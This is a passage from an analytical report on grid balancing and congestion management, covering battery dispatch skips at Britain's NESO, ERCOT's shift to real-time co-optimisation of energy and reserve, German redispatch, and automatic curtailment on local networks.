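NESO began a study of the causes in 2025. By January 2026 it had tested some explanations and was still working through others.

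| Suspected cause | NESO's assessment, January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Units held ready to correct the frequency | Strong effect |
| Zones, where a dearer unit in one replaces a cheaper one in another | Strong effect |
| Capacity held in reserve | Moderate effect |
| Errors in wind forecasts | Moderate effect |
| The way the new platform works | Moderate effect |
| Large swings in frequency | Weak effect |
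| Advice from the old dispatch software | Still testing |
| Engineers' own discretion | Still testing |
| Extra time needed to instruct many small units by hand | Not yet started |

The last row is the most direct test of the workload argument, and NESO left it until late. The study ended in April 2026, and Dyke concludes from it that no single issue drives skip rates. That is probably true, but it does not show how much each issue contributes.

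Workload was a strong explanation for skipped batteries before December 2023. Battery owners told LCP Delta that engineers had habits and a bias towards large plants, and an engineer with a few minutes and no bulk tool had good reason to pick one gas unit over six batteries. More engineers would have eased the problem, so it was one of volume rather than speed. The work of sending instructions can hardly explain recent skips. Software now sends most battery instructions and a fourth engineer works on batteries day and night, yet the control room still skipped 44% of the cheapest battery volume in July 2026.

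Zones are a more likely cause of the skipped batteries. They date from the old system, and NESO said in 2024 that it could not remove them until it had broken the link between the old software and the new. Doubling the staff would not have helped much, because each engineer would still have had a target for one zone. A national calculation would help, and so would better battery data, since an engineer who does not know how long a battery can sustain its output has a reason to prefer gas.

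Some skipping is deliberate. NESO suggests that in June and July engineers sometimes committed slower plants early and kept batteries back for flexibility closer to real time, then found that conditions had changed. NESO also attributes skipping to low and negative prices. Modo Energy counted 28 hours of negative prices from June to August, about the same monthly rate as earlier in 2026, so the price explanation looks weak.

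As in its operability strategy, NESO expects workload to become the limiting factor but gives no measurement of how close that point is. Consultants reviewed its dispatch in 2025 and made 33 recommendations, and the accompanying slides warn that complexity will "soon exceed un-aided human cognitive capacity". The first steps under that heading are common data formats, software that fills in reports, and tools for searching written notes, which would save time without changing who makes the decisions.

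### When the cheapest battery costs more

The published skip rate excludes most actions taken to manage overloaded lines. At first, the new platform ignored units that engineers had marked as being behind a full line, and engineers sent those units any instructions by hand. NESO has since been adding tools that instruct these units in bulk, first using fixed rules and then optimisation. The cheapest unit is not always the best choice, because a generator that relieves a line twice as effectively as another is better value if it costs less than twice as much.

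NESO may also have to pay a battery more than once to hold back the same energy. If a battery in Scotland plans to discharge while the lines south are full, NESO pays its owner to hold back. The owner can then sell the same energy for a later half-hour, and NESO has to pay again if the lines are still full. Kirk Wilson and colleagues call this reselling a rational response to the incentives, not malice, and estimate that it added between £58.2 million and £97.9 million to balancing costs in 2025. Even the lower figure is well above the £35 million that NESO attributes to skips. Choosing the cheapest unit in each period can therefore cost more over a day than skipping it would.

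In the summer of 2026 NESO was consulting on a rule to turn down generators before batteries behind overloaded lines. It thought it could introduce the rule within three to six months. A variant would still let batteries charge there when their price was good, which would absorb spare wind power but might let some of the cycle continue. NESO is also preparing a separate skip rate for units behind these lines. Under the proposed rule, many of the skips recorded there would be deliberate.

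## Texas moves reserve decisions from operators to a five-minute optimisation

Software has balanced supply and demand in Texas every five minutes since 2010, much as it does in Australia. But until December 2025, it could not use capacity that generators and batteries had sold as reserve for the day. When power ran short, staff at ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had to decide whether to release that reserve. The state's market monitor estimates that this arrangement inflated wholesale costs by more than $12 billion in 2023. The software now sets, every five minutes, which units produce energy and which hold reserve.

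### How the old design tied up reserve

ERCOT buys five kinds of reserve. Units that sell regulation up or regulation down adjust their output to follow a signal that ERCOT sends every four seconds. Responsive reserve, which includes Texas's Fast Frequency Response, limits sudden falls in frequency. Contingency reserve must be available within ten minutes. Non-Spin, which can come from plants that are switched off, must be available within thirty minutes.

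Under the old design, an auction the day before chose the sellers of energy and reserve together. Drake (2026) explains in *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B) Program* that the energy sales were purely financial. A company that sold reserve, however, had to provide it, using whichever of its plants it chose. If it could not, ERCOT held a supplementary auction. On the day, the five-minute software dispatched only the capacity not set aside for reserve.

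Operators could also order a plant to start when its owner had not planned to run it. ERCOT calls this reliability unit commitment and measures it in plant-hours, each equal to one plant running for an hour. After a winter storm caused long power cuts in February 2021, ERCOT adopted a policy of keeping more reserve on the grid at all times. In *Overview of 2025 State of the Market Report for ERCOT*, McDonald (2026) counts between 202 and 613 plant-hours a year from 2017 to 2020 and thousands every year since. McDonald directs the independent market monitor, which Potomac Economics runs for the Texas regulator. The average start time of the plants that operators called on also rose from about three hours to almost seven, so operators had to decide earlier, with less reliable forecasts.

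### The $12 billion dispute

ERCOT introduced contingency reserve in June 2023 to cover shortfalls, such as when solar power drops at sunset. It did so without cutting its purchases of responsive reserve, so its ten-minute reserves almost doubled. The software could not dispatch the new reserve until an operator released it. During that summer's heat, prices rose as high as $5,000 per megawatt-hour at times when the grid was not short of reserve. Potomac Economics' *2023 State of the Market Report for the ERCOT Electricity Markets* (2024) calls the shortages behind these prices artificial.

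To estimate the effect, the firm reran the five-minute calculation with 75% of the withheld capacity available. Average real-time prices from June to December were about half their actual level in the rerun. The price difference multiplied by all the demand in those hours came to more than $12 billion by the end of November. The firm also valued the improvement in reliability at $12 million, while ERCOT had paid more than $600 million for the contingency reserve that provided it.

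ERCOT replied that the $12 billion was not a direct cost and that the estimate assumed generators would have run the same plants without the new reserve, according to Bloomberg's *New Texas Power Rules Raised Costs by $12 Billion, Watchdog Says* (2023). Both objections have merit. Companies sell most Texas power in advance, so few customers paid the real-time price, and Potomac Economics writes that customers probably bore only a fraction of the cost. Its president, David Patton, nevertheless told an ERCOT committee that it came to about $400 per Texan. Potomac believes that owners would have started many of the plants anyway, but rerunning the dispatch cannot test that.

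ERCOT also blamed the hot summer, and the consultancy Aurora's press release *Weather and Thermal Plant Outages Rather than Ancillary Services Drove High Wholesale* likewise attributes the price spikes mainly to weather and plant breakdowns. This objection is weaker because the monitor reran the same hot days with the same breakdowns and changed only the amount of withheld capacity. Heat and breakdowns can explain why supply was tight without explaining why prices went so high while usable plants sat idle.

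Most stakeholders at Patton's meeting endorsed ERCOT's method of buying reserve. Supporters credited the new reserve with getting Texas through the summer without a major emergency. The regulator still promised a re-evaluation by the end of April 2024, as Energy Connects' *Texas to Revisit Power-Reserve Policies After Grid Watchdog's Concerns* reported.

Operators could keep up with release decisions, since ERCOT (2023) counted only six releases of contingency reserve in July 2023 and operators had minutes to consider each one. But the cheapest place to hold reserve could change every five minutes among more than 1,250 generating units, too often for any control room to keep moving it by hand. In September 2023, Carrie Bivens, then the monitor's director, noted in *IMM Concerns with the AS Methodology and Recommended Improvements* (Bivens, 2023) that a planned new design would end the withholding.

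### One calculation for energy and reserve

Under that design, called real-time co-optimisation, owners offer each unit's capacity as energy, reserve or both. As in Australia, the software chooses the cheapest mix of energy and reserve every five minutes. It can move reserve from one unit to another, even if different companies own them.

The software also needs a value for reserve, which it takes from a demand curve that sets a high price on each additional megawatt when little reserve remains and a low price when there is plenty. The old design used a single curve to add a premium to prices after the software had dispatched the plants. Each of the five reserves now has its own curve inside the calculation. Sheldon (2026), in *6 Months in Review*, explains that the curves lead the software to give up Non-Spin first and contingency reserve next, so that regulation up remains for its special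 purpose.

Suppose a gas unit and a battery must together meet demand and hold 40 MW of contingency reserve. The gas unit can produce 100 MW at $25 per megawatt-hour, and its owner sold the 40 MW of reserve the day before. The battery can discharge at 40 MW, and its owner offers that energy at $90 per megawatt-hour. The demand curve prices a small reserve shortfall at $15 per megawatt.

| Demand | Design | Gas unit produces | Battery produces | Reserve held | Energy price |
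|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 MW | Old | 60 MW | 35 MW | 40 MW on the gas unit | $90 |
| 95 MW | New | 95 MW | None | 40 MW on the battery | $25 |
| 110 MW | Old | 60 MW | 40 MW (10 MW short) | 40 MW on the gas unit | Up to $5,000 |
| 110 MW | New | 100 MW | 10 MW | 30 MW on the battery | $105 |

When demand is 95 MW, moving the reserve to the battery cuts the cost of running the two units from $4,650 to $2,375 an hour, a saving of about $190 every five minutes. When demand is 110 MW, the old software runs out of capacity it is allowed to use, and the price stays high until an operator releases the gas unit's 40 MW. The new software runs the gas unit at full output and accepts 10 MW less reserve. One more megawatt-hour would cost $90 to supply from the battery and $15 in lost reserve, so the price is $105.

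ERCOT used to model each battery as two devices, a generator when it discharged and a customer when it charged, with separate offers for each. It now models each battery as one device whose output ranges from full charging to full discharging, and the software accounts for how much energy the battery holds (its state of charge). If the rules required reserve to last an hour and the battery in the example held only 20 MWh, it could take over only 20 of the 40 MW.

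The calculation covers one five-minute step at a time, so it does not save a battery's energy for the evening. Owners save it by asking a higher price. Potomac Economics recommends software that would plan an hour or more ahead. ERCOT studied that idea in 2016 and found the benefits too small to justify the cost, but Texas had far fewer batteries and solar farms then.

The shape of the demand curves is also in dispute. According to a filing with the Public Utility Commission of Texas, the commission's chair wanted the new curves to reproduce the prices of the old one. The monitor wants each curve to reflect how much that reserve improves reliability. It also points out that in other markets a better reserve can usually substitute for a lesser one.

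According to Grid Status' *RTC+B, 60 Days Later in ERCOT* (2026), companies also lost the ability to manage their reserve obligations across all their plants, because ERCOT now assigns reserve to individual units. Drake reports that reserve often moves to a different unit on the day, most often for regulation.

### Four hours of live control before launch

The regulator ordered the project in 2019, and the 2021 storm delayed it. ERCOT restarted work in July 2023, expecting to finish in late 2026, and launched about a year early. The whole programme was on course to cost about $32 million (Parakkuth, 2025, *Real-Time Co-Optimization Implementation Update*).

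Companies began by testing their offers and data links in May 2025. In July and August the new software calculated dispatch from real offers, but no plant followed the results. An open-loop trial like this can expose bad data without risk to the grid, but it cannot show how frequency will behave when plants follow the software's instructions.

On 11 September, ERCOT tested the new software by letting it control the live grid for two hours from 10:35, with binding dispatch every five minutes and a regulation signal every four seconds (Mereness 2025, *Real-Time Co-optimization Update*). ERCOT repeated the test at the same hours on 30 October. Mereness's December update reports better frequency control and no new problems.

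Four hours is a short trial, and both tests took place in the late morning, so neither covered sunset, when solar output falls quickly and other plants must replace it. ERCOT made the permanent switch at 00:00 on 5 December and faced those conditions the next day. At 16:43, wind and solar were producing less than forecast, and spare capacity could not cover the demand expected half an hour later. ERCOT called on 1,415 MW of Non-Spin from plants that were switched off and used it for an hour and a half. Two generating units also failed in the first 48 hours, and frequency recovered within 15 minutes.

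Most of the early faults affected prices and payments. For five days the software failed to pass on some companies' trades of reserve. Until ERCOT and its supplier changed the settings, some five-minute runs stopped before reaching the best solution. For the first week of February the day-ahead market used an outdated network model to calculate some line limits. ERCOT could not reconstruct the correct limits, so it left the wrong prices in place.

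### The first ten months

The clearest change is in how much operators ordered plants to run. Collins (2026), ERCOT's vice president for commercial operations, reports in *Commercial Markets Update* that they ordered about 5,300 plant-hours in 2025, up from 2,000 in 2024, mostly to relieve overloaded lines. Collins gives 130 plant-hours for December, with 67% of the month's instructed hours falling before the switch on the 5th. February 2026 was the first month in more than two years with none.

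There is reason to expect such a fall because the new software can move reserve between plants. A running plant in the right place can often relieve an overloaded line, but under the old design its owner might already have committed part of its capacity to reserve. Moving that reserve to another plant frees the capacity to relieve the line, so the operator has less need to start an additional plant.

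Fewer network limits were also active (included in the software's calculation) in December and January than in November, and fewer were binding (affecting the result), according to Collins's April *Commercial Markets Update*. Congestion costs nevertheless rose in December to their highest level since April 2025. They fell in February, which ERCOT attributes to mild weather and ample supply.

Reserve was cheap in December 2025. The table gives average prices per megawatt for each hour that month, as reported by ERCOT (2026). The real-time averages cover only the period from 5 December.

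| Reserve | Day-ahead price | Real-time price |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation up | $2.23 | $0.33 |
| Regulation down | $1.86 | $0.60 |
| Responsive reserve | $1.72 | $0.24 |
| Contingency reserve | $1.72 | $0.34 |
| Non-Spin | $3.75 | $1.04 |

Texas had no real-time reserve prices before the switch, so only day-ahead prices can be compared with earlier periods. Sheldon found that these were generally lower than a year earlier for every reserve except Non-Spin. Modo Energy's *ME BESS ERCOT December 2025* (2026) reports a Non-Spin price of $3.80 after the switch, up from $2.20 in the three months before it. According to Sheldon, Potomac Economics attributed the higher price to rules on how long reserve must last and to the Non-Spin demand curve, which leads the software to buy more than ERCOT planned. The new design can therefore also create a false shortage, though at a far lower cost than the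 one in 2023.

When a winter storm that ERCOT calls Fern arrived in late January, operators still ordered more plants on, as they had before the new market. Real-time energy prices stayed mostly below day-ahead prices, and real-time reserve prices were at times far below their day-ahead level. Nicholls (2026), in *ERCOT Reforms Ace Winter but Iran Conflict and Summer Pose Bigger Test*, writes that the new market passed its first test, in a cold snap similar to ones that had caused widespread outages. The grid did come through, but it also had far more batteries than in those earlier storms.

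### New software, new batteries or mild weather

At launch, ERCOT (2025) projected savings of more than $1 billion a year. ERCOT's *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B)* (2025) also cites an earlier study that projected $2.5 billion to $6.4 billion. ERCOT's board updates in February and April 2026 and McDonald's overview in August do not report measured savings.

Sheldon, an analyst at the data company Yes Energy, comes closest to measuring the savings. Leaving out the storm, he found that the average real-time price fell from $30.20 per megawatt-hour between December 2024 and June 2025 to $26.69 in the same months a year later. That difference is worth $1.6 billion on a year's generation at December's rate, about 450 million MWh. This is consistent with ERCOT's projection, but solar's share of generation rose by about five percentage points between the two periods, and Sheldon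 did not adjust for that or for the price of gas. The $1.6 billion also overstates what the grid saves, because part of it is money transferred from generators to customers. In the 95 MW example, the payment for energy falls by about $515 in five minutes, while the cost of running the units falls by only $190.

Batteries had made reserve cheap well before the new design. The cost of reserve fell by 74% in 2024, according to *Independent Market Monitor (IMM) 2024 State of the Market Report* (McDonald, 2025). Nieboer, in *ERCOT's Battery Brawl*, estimates that batteries earned about $125 per kilowatt from reserve in 2023 and only $8 in 2025. He puts Texas's battery capacity at 9.5 GW at the start of 2025, and Drake puts it at 18.8 GW in March 2026. The premium that the old design added to prices when reserve ran short averaged two cents per megawatt-hour in 2025, the lowest on record. Reserve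 prices since December therefore continue a trend, and the new software is only partly responsible for them.

The summer of 2026 is just as hard to interpret. Demand reached a preliminary record of 91.1 GW on 22 July, compared with 85.5 GW in 2023, but prices did not spike as they had that year. Wamsted and Feaster, analysts at the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, credit solar and batteries in *Despite Record Summer Demand, Solar, Storage Kept ERCOT Prices Low* (2026). Nieboer (2026), in *Load at Play*, adds that some large customers were probably using less power to avoid transmission charges. The new software may also have helped, because it no longer withholds reserve as the old software did in 2023, but with this much spare capacity the old design might have avoided price spikes too.

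The fall in plant-hours is better evidence for the new design. If the 67% share applies to December's 130 plant-hours, operators ordered about 22 plant-hours a day in the first four days and fewer than two a day after the switch. The number of batteries hardly changed that month. But four days is a short baseline that a line outage or a cold front could distort, and February's zero is partly due to mild weather. ERCOT could settle whether the new design caused the fall by rerunning the same days under the old rules, just as the monitor reran 2023 under the new ones.

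### What people still decide

Software now makes the frequent decisions about where to hold reserve, while people set its limits and can act outside it.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which unit holds reserve for the next five minutes | Software |
| How much of each reserve to buy | ERCOT staff, who can also change the plan during the day |
| Whether to start a plant its owner left off | Operators |
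| Whether to call on Non-Spin from plants that are switched off | Operators, under a procedure that ERCOT is revising |
| How much power may flow across weak parts of the network | ERCOT staff, as limits in the calculation |
| Whether to start more plants when inertia nears the critical level | Operators |

The monitor's main complaint is now the amount of reserve. McDonald argues that ERCOT still buys far more than it needs, which holds down energy prices and weakens the case for building new plants. ERCOT answers that the reserve available at a given moment is a poor guide to safety, because wind and solar output varies and batteries run out. McDonald replies that shortages would be common if those risks were large, but shortages have become rare. That is only partly convincing, since ample reserve is one reason shortages are rare. He still finds a surplus after removing the effect of emergency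 reserves and of plants that operators ordered to run, but he does not remove the effect of the larger amounts that ERCOT buys through the market.

Batteries also make it harder to decide when to start a plant. A gas plant that needs seven hours' notice is worth starting only if batteries will be too empty to cover the evening, and McDonald describes errors in forecasting the batteries' charge as a growing problem. Battery owners can also submit wrong data. Grid Status found batteries whose stated rate of changing output was nearly 60 times the highest value from any other technology. ERCOT's checks should have kept those figures out of dispatch, but a wrong state of charge is harder to spot because any value between empty and full is plausible.

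## Redispatch workload in Germany and the Netherlands

In Texas, the dispatch software accounts for line limits when it chooses which plants run. Day-ahead auctions in the European Union account only for limits between price zones, as *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) explains. Germany is a single zone, so a wind farm on the North Sea coast can sell power to a factory in Bavaria whether or not the lines between them have room. When they don't, grid operators redispatch plants, turning some down and others up after the market has set their output. Redispatch and related measures cost Germany about €3.1 billion in 2025.

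### One overloaded line

Suppose three identical lines join North, West and South in a triangle. South's customers use 3,000 MW. A gas plant there supplies 600 MW, and North supplies the other 2,400 MW, with 2,000 MW from wind and 400 MW from coal. Power spreads over every path. The route through West consists of two lines, so it carries half as much as the direct line. The direct line therefore carries 1,600 MW and the route through West carries 800 MW. If the direct line can safely carry only 1,400 MW, the operator has to reduce its flow by 200 MW.

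Each megawatt of generation moved from North to South takes two-thirds of a megawatt off the direct line, so the operator has to move 300 MW. Raising output at a plant in West is less effective, because a third of West's power reaches South by way of North, over the same direct line. Each megawatt moved from North to West therefore relieves the line by only a third of a megawatt, and the operator has to move 600 MW.

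The costs below assume that a megawatt-hour costs €100 from the gas plant in South and €70 from one in West, and that the coal plant saves €60 of fuel for each megawatt-hour it doesn't produce. A curtailed wind farm keeps its market revenue because the operator credits the missing energy to whoever sold it. The operator also replaces a lost subsidy of €10.

| Turned down in North | Turned up | Power moved | Cost per hour |
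|---|---|---|---|
| Wind farms | Gas plant in South | 300 MW | 300 × (100 + 10) = €33,000 |
| Wind farms | Gas plant in West | 600 MW | 600 × (70 + 10) = €48,000 |
| Coal plant | Gas plant in South | 300 MW | 300 × (100 − 60) = €12,000 |

Of the two gas plants, the one with the lower price costs more to use for redispatch. Turning down the coal plant costs the least, but it may not be running on a very windy day.

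Redispatch grows faster than the wind output that causes it. In this example the direct line can take 2,100 MW from North. When North produces 2,400 MW, the operator has to move 300 MW of generation to South, and at 2,800 MW it has to move 700 MW. A sixth more output from North therefore more than doubles the redispatch.

Smaller plants also add to the workload. One instruction to a large coal unit could cut output by 300 MW, but the same cut from 100 kW solar plants would mean shutting down 3,000 of them, all running at full output. Most small plants also connect to local networks run by other companies, so the transmission operator has to work through those companies.

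Operators do much of this work before any line overloads. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* describes how they forecast congestion the day before and again during the day. They correct the predicted overloads by switching lines to different connections, by redispatch, or by countertrading, which means trading power across a border to reduce the flow. Switching costs almost nothing, so it is the most attractive option when it works.

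### What the German totals count

Germany's energy regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, publishes how much energy operators move to relieve the network. The table takes the regulator's figures up to 2024 from Statista's *Entwicklung des Volumens für das Netzengpassmanagement im deutschen Stromnetz* (2025), and the 2025 figure from the Bundesnetzagentur's *Congestion management in Q4 2025 and the full year 2025* (2026).

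| Year | Volume |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 20.2 TWh |
| 2020 | 23.3 TWh |
| 2021 | 27.5 TWh |
| 2022 | 32.8 TWh |
| 2023 | 34.3 TWh |
| 2024 | 30.3 TWh |
| 2025 | 30.3 TWh |

The volume rose by 70% in four years, then fell by 12% and stayed at that level. It includes both reductions and increases, so a megawatt-hour that an operator cuts from a northern wind farm and replaces in the south counts twice. In 2025 operators turned plants down by 15.5 TWh, turned others up by 9.6 TWh and countertraded 5.2 TWh. Renewable plants accounted for 9.4 TWh of the reductions, equal to 3.5% of all renewable generation.

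Costs depend on fuel prices as well as volume. Agora Energiewende's *Volumina und Kosten des Netzengpassmanagements, 2017–2023 und Prognose 2027*, which uses a somewhat wider count, gives yearly costs between €1.3 billion and €4.4 billion for 2017 to 2023. The regulator's figures are €2.95 billion for 2024 and a provisional €3.07 billion for 2025. Nearly a third of the 2025 total, €952 million, was mostly the cost of keeping old power stations in reserve, whether or not they ran.

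None of this measures workload directly. The regulator's annual review gives energy volumes and costs but not the number of interventions. The transmission operators publish a list of measures online from which interventions could be counted, but the count would jump in October 2021, when the operators began to include curtailed renewables.

Curtailment in Germany is shifting towards solar plants and local networks. Curtailment of solar plants almost doubled in 2025, to 2.7 TWh, while curtailment of offshore wind farms fell by 27%. Congestion on local networks caused 35% of renewable curtailment that year, up from 26% in 2024. In the sunny second quarter it caused 49%, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Redispatching with renewables in the second quarter of 2025* (2025). Curtailing a terawatt-hour from solar plants on local networks involves far more plants, and more companies, than curtailing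 the same amount from a few offshore wind farms. The number of instructions may therefore have grown since 2023 even though the amount of energy has not.

Redispatch in the busiest hours is also far above the average. In a presentation for the economy ministry (4ÜNB, 2026), Germany's four transmission operators report a record at 9:00 on 11 February 2025, when they were turning plants down by about 15.7 GW, roughly nine times the 2025 average. They put the total at 27 GW, or about 40% of German demand, and describe this as highly complex for control rooms. That total appears to count both reductions and increases, so the power actually moved was closer to a quarter of demand.

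### How Redispatch 2.0 was meant to work

Until October 2021, German grid operators curtailed renewable plants under a separate scheme, usually at short notice, and compensated the owners afterwards. The company that had sold the power had to make up the shortfall. Redispatch 2.0 brought renewable and combined heat and power plants of 100 kW or more into the same planned process as large power stations. Grid operators were to forecast congestion, choose plants in advance and replace the energy themselves.

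Redispatch requires a lot of data. Each plant's owner, or a company acting for it, sends the local network operator technical details, planned output and any outages. Network operators tell one another which plants they can offer and how far their own lines restrict the use of those plants. They may bundle many small plants into a cluster so that the upstream network operator can request a change from the group. Before a plant changes output, its network operator must notify the company that sold the power and the company that schedules the plant.

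The process works for plants connected directly to the transmission network. On local networks it never got beyond pilot projects, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Beschluss Az. BK6-23-241* (2026), the regulator's ruling of 7 May on new rules. New problems kept appearing, so automation stayed low and staff relied on many workarounds. The worst problem was replacing the curtailed energy. Large plants submit a schedule, which shows how much output an instruction removes. For most small plants, the network operator had to forecast what they would have produced, and the forecasts were often wrong. If it bought 100 MWh to replace curtailed solar power and the panels would have produced only 70 MWh, the grid had 30 MWh too much. Such errors repeatedly unbalanced the whole system, and the regulator writes that some of the resulting conditions endangered its stability. The transmission operators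 ended the pilots on 1 August 2023.

The scheme had thus disturbed the balance it was supposed to protect. BDEW's *Weiterentwicklung des Redispatch 2.0* (2024), a position paper from the main German energy industry association, lists other causes, including incorrect plant data, unsuitable control equipment, too much complexity and too little testing. BDEW's members ran much of the rollout, and BDEW had drafted the proposals that the regulator made binding, so it had some reason to spread the blame. But Consentec, the consultancy that the regulator commissioned as its expert, also found many causes.

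Companies that sold the power now replace it and receive compensation, as they did under an interim arrangement. A law in force since December 2025 makes this the rule on local networks until the end of 2031, unless a plant moves to the schedule-based method. Network operators are supposed to take over replacing the power from 2032.

So far Redispatch 2.0 has added manual work on the local networks. BDEW complains that network and plant operators settle differences over lost output by hand, which takes considerable effort and causes delays. The association of municipal utilities (VKU, 2024) reports that settlement is slow because it is not standardised, and that some sellers are owed low millions of euros. Both associations represent companies that want simpler rules and better payment, and BDEW does not estimate the hours involved. The work they describe falls mainly on office staff. Control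 rooms may have gained from better data about small plants, but the pilots' record gives little reason to assume so.

The new rules require network operators to develop uniform electronic processes for data, instructions and billing, but let them choose which plants to turn down. Staff can still use older channels for some power stations, and an instruction is valid even if the accompanying messages break the rules.

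Late notice is another problem. Network operators should normally inform sellers at least 30 minutes ahead. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Eckpunktepapier zum Erlass einer Festlegung zur Kostenerstattung im „unbilanzierten“ Redispatch* (2026) gives the example of a plant scheduled to increase its output from 55 MW to 85 MW. The network operator holds it at 55 MW but tells the seller only when the increase was due to begin. The seller needs half an hour to buy replacement power, so it is 30 MW short for two quarter-hours, or 15 MWh. The regulator proposes to pay for that energy at the imbalance price instead of the market price. If those prices were €150 and €90 per MWh, the late notice would cost an extra €900. The software that selects the plants could send the notice immediately, which would save staff a task without giving the software any more control over the selection.

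### Searching for a switching action

Redispatch relieves overloaded lines by changing how much power stations produce. Operators can also use switching, which changes the path the power takes. At a substation, lines connect to heavy conductors called busbars, and moving a line from one busbar to another can steer power away from an overloaded line without paying anyone to change output.

Finding a good arrangement is hard because there are so many. A substation with eight connections and two busbars has 128 distinct arrangements. Eight such substations together have about 72 quadrillion (128^8), and a computer checking a million per second would need more than 2,000 years to try them all. Operators rely on experience, which limits them to arrangements that have worked before. In May 2026 this was still the practice at the two European operators that *Transmission Topology Optimization using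 accelerated MapElites* studied.

TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, has introduced a tool called GridOptions to help with this search. It screens possible arrangements with fast calculations of how power would divide among the lines, then recommends strategies. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), even simple strategies could reduce congestion on lines by 10% to 20%. At that time the tool covered only eight substations, a small part of the Dutch grid, and its calculations were too slow for anything but day-ahead planning.

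When TenneT's staff choose among the suggestions, they have to keep enough spare capacity for a line failure and weigh cost against risk, so the arrangement that relieves a line most isn't always the best. The French operator's zone controllers, by contrast, act automatically.

Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, observed TenneT's control room and used GridOptions in simulated congestion cases to explore how staff could work with its recommendations. He reports that operators intervene more often, with narrower margins, and must piece together information from scattered systems when the forecast is wrong. New tools meant to help have added to the information on their screens. The Monash researchers saw much the same in Australia.

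Koster is concerned that GridOptions communicates in only one direction. It recommends actions, but operators cannot tell it why a suggestion is unsuitable or use it to work out a better one. He wants operators to refine plans with the tool, while people keep control of decisions that affect safety. Operators would also have better grounds for trusting a suggestion if they could test it against their objections. Koster worked inside TenneT with a company mentor, so his account is closer to daily practice than a consultant's but not fully independent.

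The 10% to 20% figure concerns flows on lines, not the time GridOptions saves. GridOptions might save no time if staff have to check every suggestion by hand. It could still be worth using, because replacing €33,000 an hour of redispatch with a free switching action would cover the cost of a lot of checking.

European grid operators and researchers are working on the same questions in AI4REALNET, a collaboration that develops AI for real networks. Koster (October 2025) describes it as an investigation into how AI should fit into control rooms. He considers TenneT's vision of a single AI-supported screen that would combine its separate tools to be well beyond what daily operations can yet support.

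### Staff, software or new lines

The evidence that redispatch has become more work is stronger than the evidence that it has become too much for people. According to the regulator, Germany redispatched 50% more energy in 2025 than in 2019. The shift to local networks and small plants is equally well documented. The evidence of strain in the control room comes mostly from the operators and people working with them. There are no published German figures equivalent to NESO's monthly instruction counts for Britain.

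The German operators expect two pressures to grow by 2030: higher peaks of redispatch, and congestion that appears at short notice because wind and solar forecasts are wrong. Neither needs a response within seconds, since day-ahead planning leaves hours and even a late forecast error usually leaves minutes. This is therefore a problem of volume in the sense used for Britain. More staff would help at the peaks, but a control room staffed for 15.7 GW of reductions would have far too many people for an average hour, when reductions are about 1.8 GW. Software that prepares instructions in bulk handles peaks more cheaply, and a person can still approve the total. Extra staff would also not correct wrong plant data. GridOptions helps most with congestion that operators see coming a day ahead, and much less with congestion that appears at short notice.

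New lines remove the need for redispatch, and there is some evidence that they already have. German offshore wind farms produced 9.7 TWh in the first quarter of 2026, up from 6.7 TWh a year earlier, yet operators curtailed 25% less offshore wind energy, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Congestion management in Q1 2026* (2026). Curtailment fell from about 15% of the available energy to about 8%. The regulator cites grid expansion as one reason. Total congestion volume fell by 9% and costs by 11%, but reductions on local networks rose by 43%.

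Forecasts of redispatch costs differ. In a forecast published by the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the transmission operators expect costs of €4.6 billion in 2027 and €4.9 billion a year from 2029. They also expect to turn plants down by 25 TWh a year from 2029, about 60% more than in 2025 if the two counts cover the same measures. Every figure for 2028 is exactly halfway between those for 2027 and 2029, and the figures for 2030 and 2031 repeat those for 2029, so the operators seem to have modelled only two years. A Bundestag paper cites a study for Amprion, one of the four operators, that forecasts a marked fall in costs over the next few years.

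Bottlenecks in local networks will take longer to clear. In a study for Agora Energiewende (2026), Consentec expects some to disappear within two or three years, but many areas to remain congested until well after 2030. New lines will therefore bring no relief this decade to the staff who handle these areas.

Changing what plants may sell can reduce the work sooner. *Congestion management in the day-ahead timeframe* describes contracts, introduced in the Netherlands in 2022, under which plants limit their output before the day-ahead market closes. The market then finds the replacement power, so the operator doesn't have to look for a plant to turn up, which is increasingly difficult when wind and solar have pushed conventional plants out of the market. Buyers and sellers have used these contracts widely. Germany is debating a blunter measure, proposed by the economy ministry, under which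 new plants in areas where curtailment exceeds 3% would give up compensation for up to ten years if they still chose to connect. Consentec calculates that a threshold of 10% would cut the number of such areas by 70% to 80%, so most of the congested areas it studied lose no more than 10% of their output.

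## Automatic curtailment on local networks in Britain and France

Most British local network companies offer generators connections under a system called active network management. Software measures the flow at a weak point of the network and turns down wind and solar farms when the flow nears the limit, without anyone approving each cut. This is quicker than the German process for relieving a crowded local network, which takes a long chain of forecasts and messages between companies. Owners agree to the automatic cuts when they connect, because the alternative is often to wait years for a bigger transformer or a new cable. The French transmission operator, RTE, is installing a more elaborate version of this system.

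### From a measurement to a smaller output

Suppose three wind farms feed a transformer that can safely carry 45 MW. Sensors measure the flow through it and send each reading to a controller, which compares it with two thresholds set by engineers. Above the trim threshold, say 40 MW, the controller calculates how much output to cut and sends one or more wind farms a setpoint, the most they may produce. If the flow keeps rising and reaches the trip threshold, say 44 MW, the controller disconnects wind farms. Ordinary protection relays are the backup if that fails too. When the wind drops or local customers use more power, the controller raises the setpoints again.

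All this depends on communications, which can fail. A wind farm that loses contact with the controller drops to a preset output, low enough to be safe whatever the other wind farms are doing. This wastes energy if the transformer has room, which the wind farm cannot detect on its own.

The trim threshold is below the safe limit because a cut takes several seconds to several tens of seconds to work. If the wind farms' combined output can rise by 4 MW a minute, the flow can rise another 2 MW before a 30-second cut takes effect. An operator who needed ten minutes would have to start cutting at 5 MW to be sure of staying below 45 MW. Equipment usually tolerates a modest overload for some minutes, so an operator could wait longer than that, but someone would have to watch every weak point day and night. The software saves labour and lets more power through the same transformer.

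### Three wind farms and 10 MW too much

In a strong wind the three farms could produce 50 MW, which is 10 MW above the trim threshold. Each owner's connection agreement sets the rule for dividing the cut. Under "last in, first off", the newest farm loses all its output before the next newest loses any. Under shared curtailment, each farm loses the same percentage of its output.

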